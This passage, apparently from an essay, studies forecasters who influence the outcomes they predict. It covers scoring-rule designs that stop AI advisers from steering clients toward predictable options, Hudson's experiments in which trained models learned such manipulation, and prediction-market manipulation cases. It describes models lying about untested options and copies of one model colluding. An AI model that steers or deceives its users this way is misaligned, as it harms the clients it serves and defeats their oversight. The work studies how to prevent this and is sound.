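The adviser prefers an option that fails three times in four to one that fails half the time, because its outcome is easier to predict. Choosing it raises the adviser's expected score by 0.131 and halves the client's chance of success. The Brier loss creates the same incentive, since it falls from 0.25 to about 0.19.

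Here the only forecast that anyone can check is exactly right, because the false one concerns an option the client never tried. The adviser can do this for years and keep a perfect record, whereas in the bank example a critic could eventually have measured the forecaster's small error. In the hospital, the adviser would report a 90% chance of death without extra care and a higher chance with it. The staff would then withhold the care, and the adviser's expected loss would fall from 0.16 to 0.09.

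Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem extends beyond the log score to all *symmetric* scoring rules, which treat all outcomes alike and so don't depend on which ones the client wants. If the client always takes the option that looks best, no symmetric rule can give a single adviser a strict incentive to be honest about the option taken without also giving the adviser a reason to lie about the others.

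With other ways of choosing, the adviser may even lie about the option that the client takes. Suppose a board approves a project only if its forecast chance of success is at least 95%, and otherwise falls back on a plan that works half the time. The project's true chance is 90%. An honest adviser gets the fallback plan and a Brier loss of 0.25, while one who says 95% gets the project and a loss of 0.0925. Boeken and colleagues build their own impossibility proof on cases of this shape, in which the client takes the predictable option only after hearing a particular falsehood. (This board happens to benefit from the lie.)

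### Trying every option now and then

The adviser can lie about option 1 without penalty because nobody tests the lie, so the client could sometimes test it. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) have the client choose an option at random, giving each some chance, and divide the adviser's score by the probability of choosing that option.

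Suppose the client takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of the option taken. The adviser's expected score is then the sum of the expected scores for both forecasts, as if the client had tried both options. Honest forecasts have an expected score of −0.693 − 0.562 = −1.255. Reporting 0.2 for option 1 gives −1.479, so the lie now lowers the expected score by 0.223. Chen and colleagues compare the client to an overworked teaching assistant who marks one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

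In this example, getting honest forecasts lowers the client's chance of success only from 50% to 49.75%. But the client must give every option some chance, however terrible it is. Chen and colleagues prove that this is true of any scheme that makes honesty about every option strictly best. The hospital would have to withhold extra care from some patients whom it expects to die without it. Making the bad option rarer helps only up to a point. If the client chooses an option one time in a million, the scheme multiplies the score by a million when that option comes up, and a model in training would need an enormous number of decisions to learn from it.

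The client must also know the exact probabilities and be willing to carry out a bad option if it is drawn. Hudson doubts that people can commit to this when an option is bad enough. If the adviser shares that doubt, it can again lie without penalty.

### Giving the adviser a share

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the client's choice deterministic and change what the adviser earns. The client takes the option the adviser recommends, and the adviser receives a share of the client's *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is. If success is worth a dollar and the adviser gets 1% of it, recommending option 1 earns half a cent on average and option 2 a quarter of a cent. A stake in the outcome gave the software forecasters a reason to push the target in one direction, but an adviser who can only recommend will push it in the direction the client wants.

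The client can also learn how good the recommended option is by selling the shares at a rising price, since the adviser stops buying when the next share costs more than it seems worth. In a simple version, an adviser who reports a chance of success m receives m shares and pays m²/2 for them. If the true chance is q, the expected profit is

mq − m²/2

The expected payment is highest at m = q, where it equals q²/2. The adviser therefore expects 0.125 from option 1 and 0.031 from option 2, and does best by recommending option 1 and reporting 50%. For a project that either succeeds or fails, the payment equals half a share in the project minus half the Brier loss. The half share outweighs the incentive to recommend a project because its failure is easy to predict.

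With more than two outcomes, the client learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a scheme which never rewards a bad recommendation can strictly reward honesty about which option is best and its expected utility, but not about the rest of the forecast for that option. A company considering a merger would learn the merger's expected value, but could not give the adviser a reason to estimate the risk of bankruptcy honestly. Any extra reward for getting that risk right would tempt the adviser to recommend mergers whose results are easy to predict.

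Boeken and colleagues avoid this limit by adding an assumption. If the client knows that any two options differ in expected utility by more than some amount Δ, they can pay the adviser the utility plus an accuracy bonus of at most Δ. The bonus is then too small to justify recommending a worse option. In the running example, the gap is 0.25, so the client could offer a bonus of 0.2 times one minus the Brier loss. An honest adviser expects 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65, and one who steers the client to option 2 expects about 0.41. With the bonus, the adviser does strictly best by giving a full and honest forecast for the recommended option. However, the client has to know Δ before getting the advice, which is difficult. Boeken and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable for a choice such as whether to risk a dangerous operation, where the two options are unlikely to be nearly equal in value.

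Hudson's main objection to paying in shares is that the client has to specify a utility function, which is often difficult. This seems a little too strong, because the client can wait and grade only the outcome that occurs. Hudson also raises the more serious problem that some outcomes change what the client values or their ability to report it. An adviser paid according to the client's report would then have a reason to recommend whatever makes that report more favorable.

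A client who pays several advisers in this way must also make sure that none of them profits when the project fails, so they cannot be allowed to bet against it as traders can in an ordinary market. The client also cannot simply pay each adviser according to how much their information changed the decision.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Boeken and colleagues' other repair scored banks in pairs, so that the forecaster was penalized only for error. When there are several options, the client groups past cases by the option taken and estimates the uncertainty within each group, which requires at least two outcomes per option.

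In the running example, an honest adviser then expects a penalty of zero, and so does one who lies about option 1, since the forecast for option 2 is accurate. The adviser no longer gains by lying, but it has no incentive to be honest either. To break the tie, the client would again have to give every option some chance of being chosen. An advantage of this repair over conditioning alone is that it doesn't require forecast-invariance, only that some accurate forecast exists for the options the client might take.

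### Two advisers scored against each other

Hudson's method also subtracts the uncertainty, but gets it from a second adviser's score instead of from repeated cases. Both advisers forecast the result of every option. The client takes one, observes the outcome y, and pays the first adviser

S₁ = s(p₁, y) − s(p₂, y)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the option taken. The second adviser receives the same amount with the sign reversed, so the payments add up to zero. With more than two advisers, the client pays each one their own score minus the average score of the others.

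With the Brier loss, one can see directly why a predictable world no longer pays. If the option taken succeeds with probability q, the difference between the advisers' expected losses is

[(p₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(p₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (p₁ − q)² − (p₂ − q)²

The uncertainty term appears in both brackets and cancels. Under the log score, moving the client from option 1 to option 2 still raises each adviser's score by 0.131, but it raises the rival's score by the same amount.

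The client also needs a rule for when the advisers disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the client believes the more favourable forecast for each option. The table shows the result in the running example under the log score, when both advisers report 25% for option 2.

| A's forecast for option 1 | B's forecast for option 1 | Option taken | A's expected payment | B's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
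| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 | −0.223 | +0.223 |
| 20% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If B is honest, A's lie doesn't change the decision, and A loses 0.223. If both lie, either can gain 0.223 by switching to the truth, so joint lying is not an equilibrium (a situation in which no adviser gains by changing only their own forecasts). Overstating option 2 also fails, because the client takes that option and the honest rival wins. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the client takes the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and both advisers forecast that option honestly.

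The advisers may still be somewhat wrong about option 2, which nobody tests. But if A put option 2's chance of success below about 8%, B could claim slightly more than 50%, get the client to take it, and beat A despite exaggerating. So a large lie about an option gives the rival a reason to get the client to try it.

Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this, so developers who want honest advice of this sort have to build in the competition deliberately. If the client also randomises, the method improves on that of Chen and colleagues, because it can produce strictly honest forecasts for every option the client is willing to try while catastrophic options keep a probability of zero.

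### Training models to compete

Hudson tested the method in a small artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated client with randomly generated preferences chose among the actions, favouring those with forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the log score, and the gradient included the effect of each forecast on the client's decision. Ordinary gradient training ignores that effect, as it did for the newspaper's model. Hudson included it so that training would reward manipulation.

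In the first experiment, a model trained without competition became the most accurate about whichever action the client took, because it had learned to steer the client towards predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the client's utility stopped improving. The problem was self-reinforcing because the worse a forecast was, the more the model gained by steering the client away from that action, and so the less it gained by correcting the forecast.

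Hudson compared this with two forms of competition. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. In the other, Hudson used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. In both cases, accuracy kept improving across all the actions and the client ended up significantly better off.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. One way to retrain it was to cut the gradient through the client's decision, which resembles training on historical data. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well, as expected, because the two methods produce nearly the same updates. Competition between the two dropout forecasts removed the manipulation faster and more thoroughly than cutting the gradient, and gave the client higher utility. Hudson suggests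 that when the forecasts differ, the more accurate side gains when the client takes an action that the model had been steering the client away from.

The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or sampled more than two competitors. They support the claim that the incentive works as designed, and the second experiment shows that it can undo a habit as well as prevent one. They are weaker evidence about real advice. In the main experiments, the client gives every action some chance of being chosen, which is easier than the strict choice in the theorem, although a version limited to actions of above-median value gave similar results. The competing forecasts also come from one model, so the knowledge behind them never differs much.

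### Unequal knowledge and collusion

Hudson's theorems assume that every adviser knows the true probabilities. Suppose instead that B wrongly believes option 2 has a 60% chance of success, while A knows it is 25%. Both know that option 1 has a 50% chance. A client who believes the more favourable forecast takes option 2 despite A's honest warning.

If the client averages the forecasts, honest reports give option 2 an average of 42.5%, and the client correctly takes option 1. But A then earns nothing for its more accurate forecast of option 2. If A instead reports 30% for option 1, that option's average falls to 40% and the client switches to option 2, where A beats B by 0.253. A is repeating its original lie about option 1, this time so that the client chooses the option B is wrong about.

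Chen and colleagues describe the same motive in a *decision market*, where traders forecast the result of each option. Traders earn money for improving on the previous forecast, but get nothing for options the company doesn't take. In one example, the market gives solar power a two-thirds chance of profit and wind power two fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one third. If the trader says so, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

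Hudson leaves open the problem of advisers with unequal knowledge, but considers it less worrying when both advisers are part of the same model. A client who can grade outcomes could instead divide the work between two experts. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, the client always follows the first expert's recommendation and pays that expert in proportion to the client's resulting utility. The client pays the second expert by the Brier score for predicting the result. The second expert has no say in the choice, so it cannot steer the client towards a predictable option, and the two experts don't need to know the same things.

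Collusion looks harmless if one counts only the scores, because the payments add up to zero and two advisers cannot both gain by lying together. In a preprint of the paper, Hudson shows that cooperation can also help a client who averages three or more forecasts. One honest adviser may be unable to outweigh several who understate the best option, but if all but one of the advisers report honestly together, they can outweigh the understatement and profit from doing so.

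But the last row of the table shows that the advisers also lose nothing by lying together. Each could earn 0.223 by breaking the agreement, which should be enough to make two strangers who meet once break it. It may not be enough for two copies of one model, if each expects the other to do whatever it does itself. The scores give such a pair no reason to prefer option 2, but other interests might. If both advisers own shares in the firm that would carry out option 2, they can agree to report 20% for option 1 without lowering either score.

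## People who bet on or forecast what they control

On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, told investors at the end of an earnings call that he had been watching a betting market on what the company would say. He then listed the words Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and web3 to get them in before the call ended. People had bet about $84,000 on Kalshi and Polymarket on which words would come up, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Both exchanges run "mention markets", where the payout depends on what somebody says in public.

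Armstrong didn't need anyone to believe him, unlike the newspaper's AI and the client's adviser, because saying "staking" was itself the event being predicted. His speech was therefore also an action, and it could not be false. Anyone with complete control over a target can forecast it with certainty and be right.

Bettors who held contracts on those words won, and some thanked Armstrong online. It is not known whether anyone at Coinbase made money, and DL News' *Coinbase CEO concludes earnings call by swaying prediction markets. ‘This was fun’* described it as unclear whether Armstrong or other employees had placed bets. Armstrong said he acted spontaneously after a colleague posted a link in a chat, and the company said its internal controls forbid employees to take part in prediction markets about Coinbase. The $84,000 is trading volume, which counts a contract again each time somebody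 resells it, so it doesn't measure anyone's winnings.

### Bets on one's own conduct

In a case from February 2026, the profit is known. Kalshi listed a contract on whether George Santos, a former US congressman, would attend the State of the Union address on 24 February. A contract of this kind, called an *event contract*, pays a fixed sum if the event happens, so its price serves as a rough forecast. Santos traded the contract while posting about his plans. Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026) sets out the sequence found by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator:

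| Date | What Santos posted | Price | What he traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–22 February | | | Bought "Yes" |
| 22 February | Asked which suit he should wear to the address | "Yes" rose sharply | Sold all his "Yes" contracts |
| 23 February | Called his trip a nightmare and suggested the weather might cancel the address | "Yes" fell | |
| 23 February, hours later | Insisted in a video that he would attend | "Yes" rose | Began buying "No" about 40 minutes later |
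| 24 February | Wrote that he was watching from an airport | "No" rose | Sold his "No" contracts |

He made about $17,500. The video is the most telling step because a rise in "Yes" makes "No" cheaper, and he then bought "No", so he could profit from price movements in both directions. He had sold his "Yes" contracts before the address, so the first round of trades depended only on other traders believing the posts, not on whether he attended.

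Santos agreed to give up the profit, pay an equal penalty and stay out of CFTC-regulated markets for three years. He did not admit wrongdoing, and his lawyer said the settlement "should not be mistaken for an admission" (Foley & Lardner, 2026). The case was the CFTC's first for manipulation in a prediction market.

The CFTC could not easily have called this insider trading. In US commodities law, that offence generally requires misusing information in breach of a duty to its source, and as Akin Gump point out, Santos could not misappropriate his own travel plans. A staff member who secretly traded on the same plans might have committed the offence.

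Gabriel Perez, a White House employee who operated the teleprompter for President Trump's speeches, did face a case over information that belonged to somebody else. He traded on Kalshi's mention markets between December 2025 and February 2026. Renshaw reports for Reuters that Perez made a profit of $107,539, which he had to repay along with a $65,000 penalty. Unlike Armstrong, who could choose the words, Perez had only read them in advance, but the result is much the same for the person on the other side of the bet.

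These penalties may not be large enough to deter anyone. Leaving aside trading bans, legal costs and embarrassment, someone in Santos's position gains $17,500 if nobody notices and loses $17,500 if the CFTC acts, so the scheme breaks even at a 50% chance of getting caught. On Perez's figures, the scheme loses money on average only if that chance exceeds 62%.

### What the rules forbid

The lawyers Levin, Deegan and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, distinguish "informational risk", where a trader misuses confidential information, from "structural risk", where a trader can influence the event. Federal law only partly covers structural risk. The CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, forbids deception and manipulation but doesn't require traders to disclose everything they know. Someone who quietly bets on their own decision and then carries it out, without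 saying anything misleading, is harder to pursue under this rule than Santos was.

Kalshi's own Rule 5.17(z) goes much further and bars anyone with any influence on an event from trading on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Kalshi doesn't have to show that the trader lied, broke a duty or used the influence. In April 2026, it disciplined three political candidates who had bet on their own campaigns. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, one of them had also traded on who would run for public office that year, and his own candidacy was up to him. The other two had each bought less than $100 worth of contracts, and Kalshi fined them $539.85 and $784. It suspended all three for five years.

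A ban like this removes the speaker's stake, and Armstrong would have broken it by trading on Kalshi. But a chief executive with no bet can still decide who wins. The remaining option is not to list such contracts. The law firm Katten notes that exchanges must already list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Yet Akin Gump observes that contracts on what one person will do or say remain widely available, although CFTC guidance warns about them.

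In June 2026, the CFTC proposed to replace its blanket ban on certain kinds of event contract with a case-by-case review of whether a contract is against the public interest. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the review would consider the risk of manipulation, problems in deciding the outcome and leaks by insiders. Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that, for sport, the CFTC favours contracts on aggregate results, such as a final score, over those that depend on one person's actions. A single player can miss one shot on purpose far more easily than decide a whole match.

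But the review covers contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming, along with any similar activities the CFTC may add. A contract on whether a politician will attend a speech doesn't obviously belong on that list. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) puts trading on its registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025, so exchanges have a lot to monitor. A separate rule, which the CFTC made final in November 2026, moves event contracts to the reporting system for futures from 29 January 2027 and requires exchanges to collect data on who is trading (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). This should help exchanges a little, because they can check whether a trader is the subject of the contract.

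The most serious alleged case recalls the old worry that a market on terrorism could pay somebody to commit it. In April 2026, the CFTC accused Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, of making more than $404,000 on Polymarket by betting on the removal of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, an operation he had helped to plan. The complaint concerns his use of classified information and doesn't allege that the bet changed the operation, but a planner who could win that much money has a reason to prefer one plan to another.

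### Paying forecasters so that sabotage costs them money

People who can influence an event often know the most about it, so excluding them all loses useful information. For example, a company that wants to know whether a product will launch on time would like to ask the employees building it. Shi and colleagues studied how to pay such forecasters without giving them a reason to cause harm, and they call a payment scheme with this property *principal-aligned*.

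Suppose a launch has a 60% chance of being on time, and the company rewards an employee for a low Brier loss. An honest forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the employee sabotages the launch so that it is late and forecasts a 0% chance of it being on time, the loss is zero. The reward therefore gives the employee a reason to sabotage the launch, even though the scoring rule is proper and the forecast after the sabotage is honest.

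Now suppose the company pays the employee, in dollars,

2p − p² if the launch is on time, and −p² if it is late

where p is the forecast chance of an on-time launch. If the true chance is q, the expected payment is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The employee still does best by setting p equal to q, so the rule is proper. An honest employee can expect q², which grows with the chance of success.

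| What the employee does | Forecast | Expected Brier loss | Expected payment under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the launch alone | 60% | 0.24 | $0.36 |
| Sabotages it | 0% | 0 | $0 |
| Works harder and raises the chance to 70% | 70% | 0.21 | $0.49 |

Sabotage now costs the employee 36 cents. The new payment is a dollar for an on-time launch minus the Brier loss. This is twice the payment in the share scheme that Oesterheld and Conitzer use for a single adviser, though their adviser influenced the client's choice, while the employee acts directly on the outcome.

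With two outcomes, a proper rule is principal-aligned if an honest forecaster's expected payment never falls as the outcome the company wants becomes more likely. The Brier rule fails this test because an honest forecaster's expected loss is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of that outcome, and this loss grows as q rises from zero to one half. A bonus of less than a dollar is sometimes enough to fix this. To deter an employee from destroying the launch completely, the bonus in dollars only has to exceed the chance that the launch would have been late anyway. That chance is 40% here, so the bonus must exceed 40 cents. But the company is asking for a forecast because it doesn't know that chance, and for a project that is almost certain to be late, the necessary bonus approaches the full dollar.

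### Why many forecasters make this expensive

Shi and colleagues also prove an "overpayment" result. Roughly, with n forecasters, any principal-aligned mechanism costs the principal, in the worst case, on the order of n times as much as a mechanism without this protection.

A common way for a company to pay many forecasters cheaply is to have employees forecast in turn and pay each one the score of their own forecast minus the score of the previous one. When the payments are added up, most of the scores cancel, so the company pays only for the improvement from the starting forecast to the last one. If the sequence starts at 50% and ends at an honest 60%, the expected total is one cent, however many people take part.

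Subtracting the previous forecast's score brings back the incentive to sabotage, even under the new rule, because anyone who lowers the forecast gains when the launch is late. An employee who inherits a 60% forecast of an on-time launch earns nothing by leaving it unchanged. If the employee instead makes the launch late and forecasts 0%, they score 0 and the previous forecast scores −0.36, so they earn the difference of 36 cents.

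The company can prevent this by paying each of the ten employees the full amount, without subtracting anything. It then expects to pay $3.60 instead of one cent, and it could owe up to $10. Any of the ten might be able to wreck the launch alone, so each needs a personal stake in its success. Paying each person a tenth as much would lower the total, but it would also reduce their incentive to gather information by the same proportion.

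An exchange such as Kalshi cannot use this solution, because it pays winning traders with money from losing ones. For every trader who gains if a launch is on time, another gains if it is late, so no payout formula can give both a stake in success. Excluding people who can influence the outcome therefore looks more practical for an open market, even though the market also loses their knowledge.

An outside bet can also outweigh the incentive created by the company's payments. If contracts that pay a dollar for a late launch cost 40 cents elsewhere, an employee who buys one and sabotages the launch makes 60 cents on the contract and loses 36 cents in expected pay. The company would have to know about the contract to correct for it.

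Shi and colleagues extend the model to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions. The limits on actions make the problem easier. For example, an employee who could only reduce the chance of an on-time launch from 60% to 50% would gain nothing by doing so under the ordinary Brier rule, because the expected loss would rise from 0.24 to 0.25. Even so, Shi and colleagues find a similar overpayment result in the extended model.

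The dollar bonus also makes another way to cheat more attractive. An employee who can get an unfinished product declared "launched" may forecast 100% and collect a full dollar, because the payment depends on the recorded outcome.

### Managers who forecast their own earnings

Each year, many company managers publish a forecast of their company's earnings and later oversee the accounts that show whether it was right. Event contracts now let people bet on corporate earnings, and the US securities regulator is watching prediction markets for insider trading, according to Stephanie (2026), in *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading*. Managers had reasons to meet their forecasts long before these contracts existed, because missing one can lower the share price, damage a manager's reputation and lead to lawsuits from investors.

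Managers can adjust reported earnings because accounts depend on judgement. A company that has sold goods on credit, for example, must estimate how many customers will never pay. A lower estimate raises this year's profit without bringing in any cash. Accountants call the gap between earnings and cash flow *accruals*. Researchers use a statistical model to estimate the normal accruals for a similar company, and treat the remainder as *discretionary accruals*, a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures.

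In *On the Association between Voluntary Disclosure and Earnings Management* (1999), Ron Kasznik studied several hundred annual earnings forecasts that managers of US companies had issued, mostly in the late 1980s, and tested whether discretionary accruals moved earnings towards the forecasts. He found that managers tended to use accruals to raise earnings that would otherwise have fallen short, but he found no matching evidence that they lowered earnings that would otherwise have exceeded the forecast. This asymmetry fits managers' incentives, since investors rarely sue when earnings beat a forecast.

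A forecast followed by such an adjustment makes the reported number match the forecast, which looks to outsiders like good forecasting. The weak point in the evidence is its measure, discretionary accruals. These are the accruals that the model fails to explain, and an unusual year can produce large ones without any manipulation. The asymmetry makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

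Managers can also change what other people expect. Share prices react to the *earnings surprise*, the difference between reported earnings and outside analysts' forecasts, so managers can act to raise reported earnings or talk analysts into lowering their forecasts. If analysts expect $1.05 a share and the company is going to earn $1.00, managers can use accruals to report $1.06 or persuade the analysts to lower their forecast to $0.99. Either turns a five-cent shortfall into a one-cent positive surprise.

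In *Management's Incentives to Avoid Negative Earnings Surprises* (2002), Dawn Matsumoto tested whether companies avoid missing analysts' forecasts by raising reported earnings or by guiding the forecasts down. The companies that most often met or beat forecasts tended to have more to lose, such as those with many institutional shareholders that trade frequently, or those that relied more on the confidence of customers and employees. Among the companies that met expectations, she looked for unusually high accruals and for forecasts lower than a model based on the company's earlier results would have predicted. She concluded that both methods play a part.

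But a low forecast doesn't prove that anyone misled the analysts. In the example, managers who tell analysts to expect $1.00 are correcting an error, and only the last cent of the reduction is misleading. Matsumoto's model can show that the forecast was lower than usual for such a company, but not what the managers believed when they talked it down.

Later research gives more reason to suspect that managers have a motive for guiding analysts' forecasts down. In *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (2004), Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki studied the pattern in which analysts start out optimistic and then lower their forecasts until the company can beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers went on to sell shares after the earnings announcement. A simple effort to correct analysts' mistakes would not easily explain that link to share sales.

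Managers may also meet an earnings target by changing the business itself. Auditors can object to an overly optimistic estimate of unpaid bills, but cutting the research budget is legal. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed more than 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. These are answers to a questionnaire, so they don't show how often executives do it. But people seldom exaggerate their willingness to harm their own company, and the answers suggest that many executives regard the practice as normal.

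### Central banks that forecast their own interest rates

A central bank that forecasts its own short-term interest rate has even more control over the number it predicts, because it sets that rate. New Zealand's central bank has published such forecasts since 1997, Norway's since 2005 and Sweden's since 2007. The US Federal Reserve has published its policymakers' individual rate projections since 2012.

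If a government rewarded a central bank for accurately forecasting its own interest rate, the bank could get a perfect score by setting whatever rate it had published, even if a recession had begun since. Governments judge central banks mainly on inflation, and often on employment too, so the bank's reward depends on the economy. The forecast is useful to the bank because households, companies and investors respond to it. If they expect rates to stay low, long-term loans become cheaper today.

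That response depends on whether people think they have heard a forecast or a commitment. Jeffrey Campbell, Charles Evans and colleagues named the two kinds of guidance in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012). *Delphic* guidance, named after the Greek oracle, is a forecast of the economy and of how the bank will probably react to it. *Odyssean* guidance is a public commitment, named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

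The same sentence can have opposite effects depending on whether people read it as a forecast or a promise. In August 2011, the Federal Reserve announced that economic conditions were likely to keep its interest rate exceptionally low "at least through mid-2013". Someone who took this as a forecast would have learned that the Federal Reserve expected two more bad years, and might have spent less, but someone who took it as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery had reason to borrow and spend more.

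The promise is more useful than a forecast when rates are near zero and the bank cannot cut them much further, but it is also harder to believe. Once the economy has recovered, the bank will want to raise rates to hold down inflation, and nothing physically prevents it. Unless the bank has a reason to keep its word, the promise is *cheap talk*, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and is not bound by. An Odyssean promise works only if the bank will keep it even when the facts give it a reason not to, whereas a sincere forecaster may change a forecast when the facts change.

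Campbell and colleagues tried to find out how people had understood the Federal Reserve's past statements by comparing unexpected movements in interest-rate markets around its announcements with changes in private economists' forecasts. After news of higher rates, economists tended to lower their unemployment forecasts, as though they had concluded that the Federal Reserve knew something good about the economy. A pure surprise about policy should have led them to expect more unemployment.

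Michael Bauer and Eric Swanson disputed this reading in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"* (2023). They argued that good economic news often comes out shortly before an announcement, and that both the Federal Reserve and private economists respond to it. Once they accounted for that news, little of the effect remained. Their explanation seems simpler, and it weakens the evidence that listeners treated the statements as oracles, though it doesn't show that listeners treated them as promises.

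Campbell and colleagues suggested pairing a commitment with clear conditions for ending it. In December 2012, the Federal Reserve adopted such conditions, saying it would keep its rate near zero at least while unemployment stayed above 6.5% and expected inflation remained close to its goal. The public could check these conditions, which made a broken promise easier to spot than a revised forecast. But "at least" left the bank free to wait longer, and it did. Unemployment fell below 6.5% in the spring of 2014, and the Federal Reserve first raised its rate in December 2015. The August 2011 statement had therefore come true with more than two years to spare, which is consistent with both a kept promise and a correct forecast of a slow recovery.

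## Prediction systems retrained on outcomes they have influenced

A bank that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan also sets the loan's interest rate. If its model predicts a high risk of default, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on what happened to those loans. A central bank knows that it sets the rate it forecasts, but a lender may not realise that it influences defaults, because its records don't show which customers would have defaulted at a lower interest rate.

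Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the framework that most later work uses, and a bank like this is their opening example. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the source of the data stays the same whichever model one trains. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model in use. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the mix of customers and outcomes that the bank sees once it uses that model. The model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data it gives rise to:

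PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A *performatively stable* model is the best one for the data it produces, so a bank that retrains on those data gets the same model. The framework also covers customers who change how they look to the model without changing how they behave. In the paper's simulated bank, applicants adjust details such as their number of open credit lines to seem safer, but they are still just as likely to default.

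### A lender's forecasts, round by round

Suppose the customers in a group of similar borrowers default with probability

q = 0.2 + 0.5p

where p is the model's forecast. At a forecast of zero, the bank charges its lowest rate and 20% default. Every ten points of predicted risk raise the rate enough to cause another five points of defaults.

The bank first forecasts that 0% of customers will default, and 20% do. It retrains, forecasts 20% and raises its interest rates accordingly, and 30% default. The next forecasts are 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and they approach 40%, where the forecast matches the default rate. An auditor who checks the model at that point will find it accurate, although twice as many customers default as at the lowest interest rate.

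Perdomo and colleagues prove when retraining settles down like this. The loss must curve upward by at least some amount γ everywhere, and its gradient must change at most β times as fast as the model or the data. If a one-unit change in the settings moves the data by at most ε, retraining converges to a single stable model whenever

ε < γ/β

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below one. The lender's ε is 0.5, so the gap to 40% halves each round. If each point of predicted risk added a full point to the default rate, so that q = 0.2 + p, the forecast would rise by twenty points a round until everyone defaulted.

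When the outcome's response to the forecast jumps, there may be no stable model. In another of the paper's examples, which works like the Covid-19 case, retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction* that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously, a guarantee that is lost when the response jumps. If one plots the outcome against the forecast on a square, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right must touch the diagonal, where the two are equal.

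### When the accurate forecast is worse for borrowers

Like ordinary gradient descent for the newspaper's model, retraining ignores what a different forecast would have done to the borrowers. If the bank counts that influence, the expected Brier loss simplifies to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.1p

| Forecast | Customers who default | Penalty for error | Remaining uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
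| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A bank that minimised performative risk would therefore forecast that nobody will default, even though it knows that 20% will. This false forecast leads to half as many defaults as the accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model's predictions, but in this example their upper bound on the distance is 50 percentage points, and the actual distance is 40.

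The optimal model can also produce more defaults than retraining does. In a slightly riskier group with the same response to the forecast, 30% of borrowers default at the lowest interest rate. Retraining settles at 60%. The expected loss is now 0.3 − 0.1p, so the best-scoring forecast is 100%, and 80% default. A model that could distinguish the two groups would forecast 0% for the first and 100% for the riskier one. Their default rates would then differ by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 if both groups received the lowest interest rate.

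Neither definition includes borrowers' welfare. The same is true in medicine, where the stakes can be higher. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. They also report a dispute over whether developers should use such influence for good ends or try to counteract it. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds neither answer satisfactory, because using the influence may let people's values undermine a model's credibility, while counteracting it may lose real benefits.

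The lender can avoid part of this dispute by asking for a separate forecast at each interest rate, as the intensive care unit did for each level of care, and then choosing the rate openly. The forecast of 20% at the lowest rate is both honest and good news for the borrower, though the lender may not be able to afford to lend at that rate.

### Learning, steering and power

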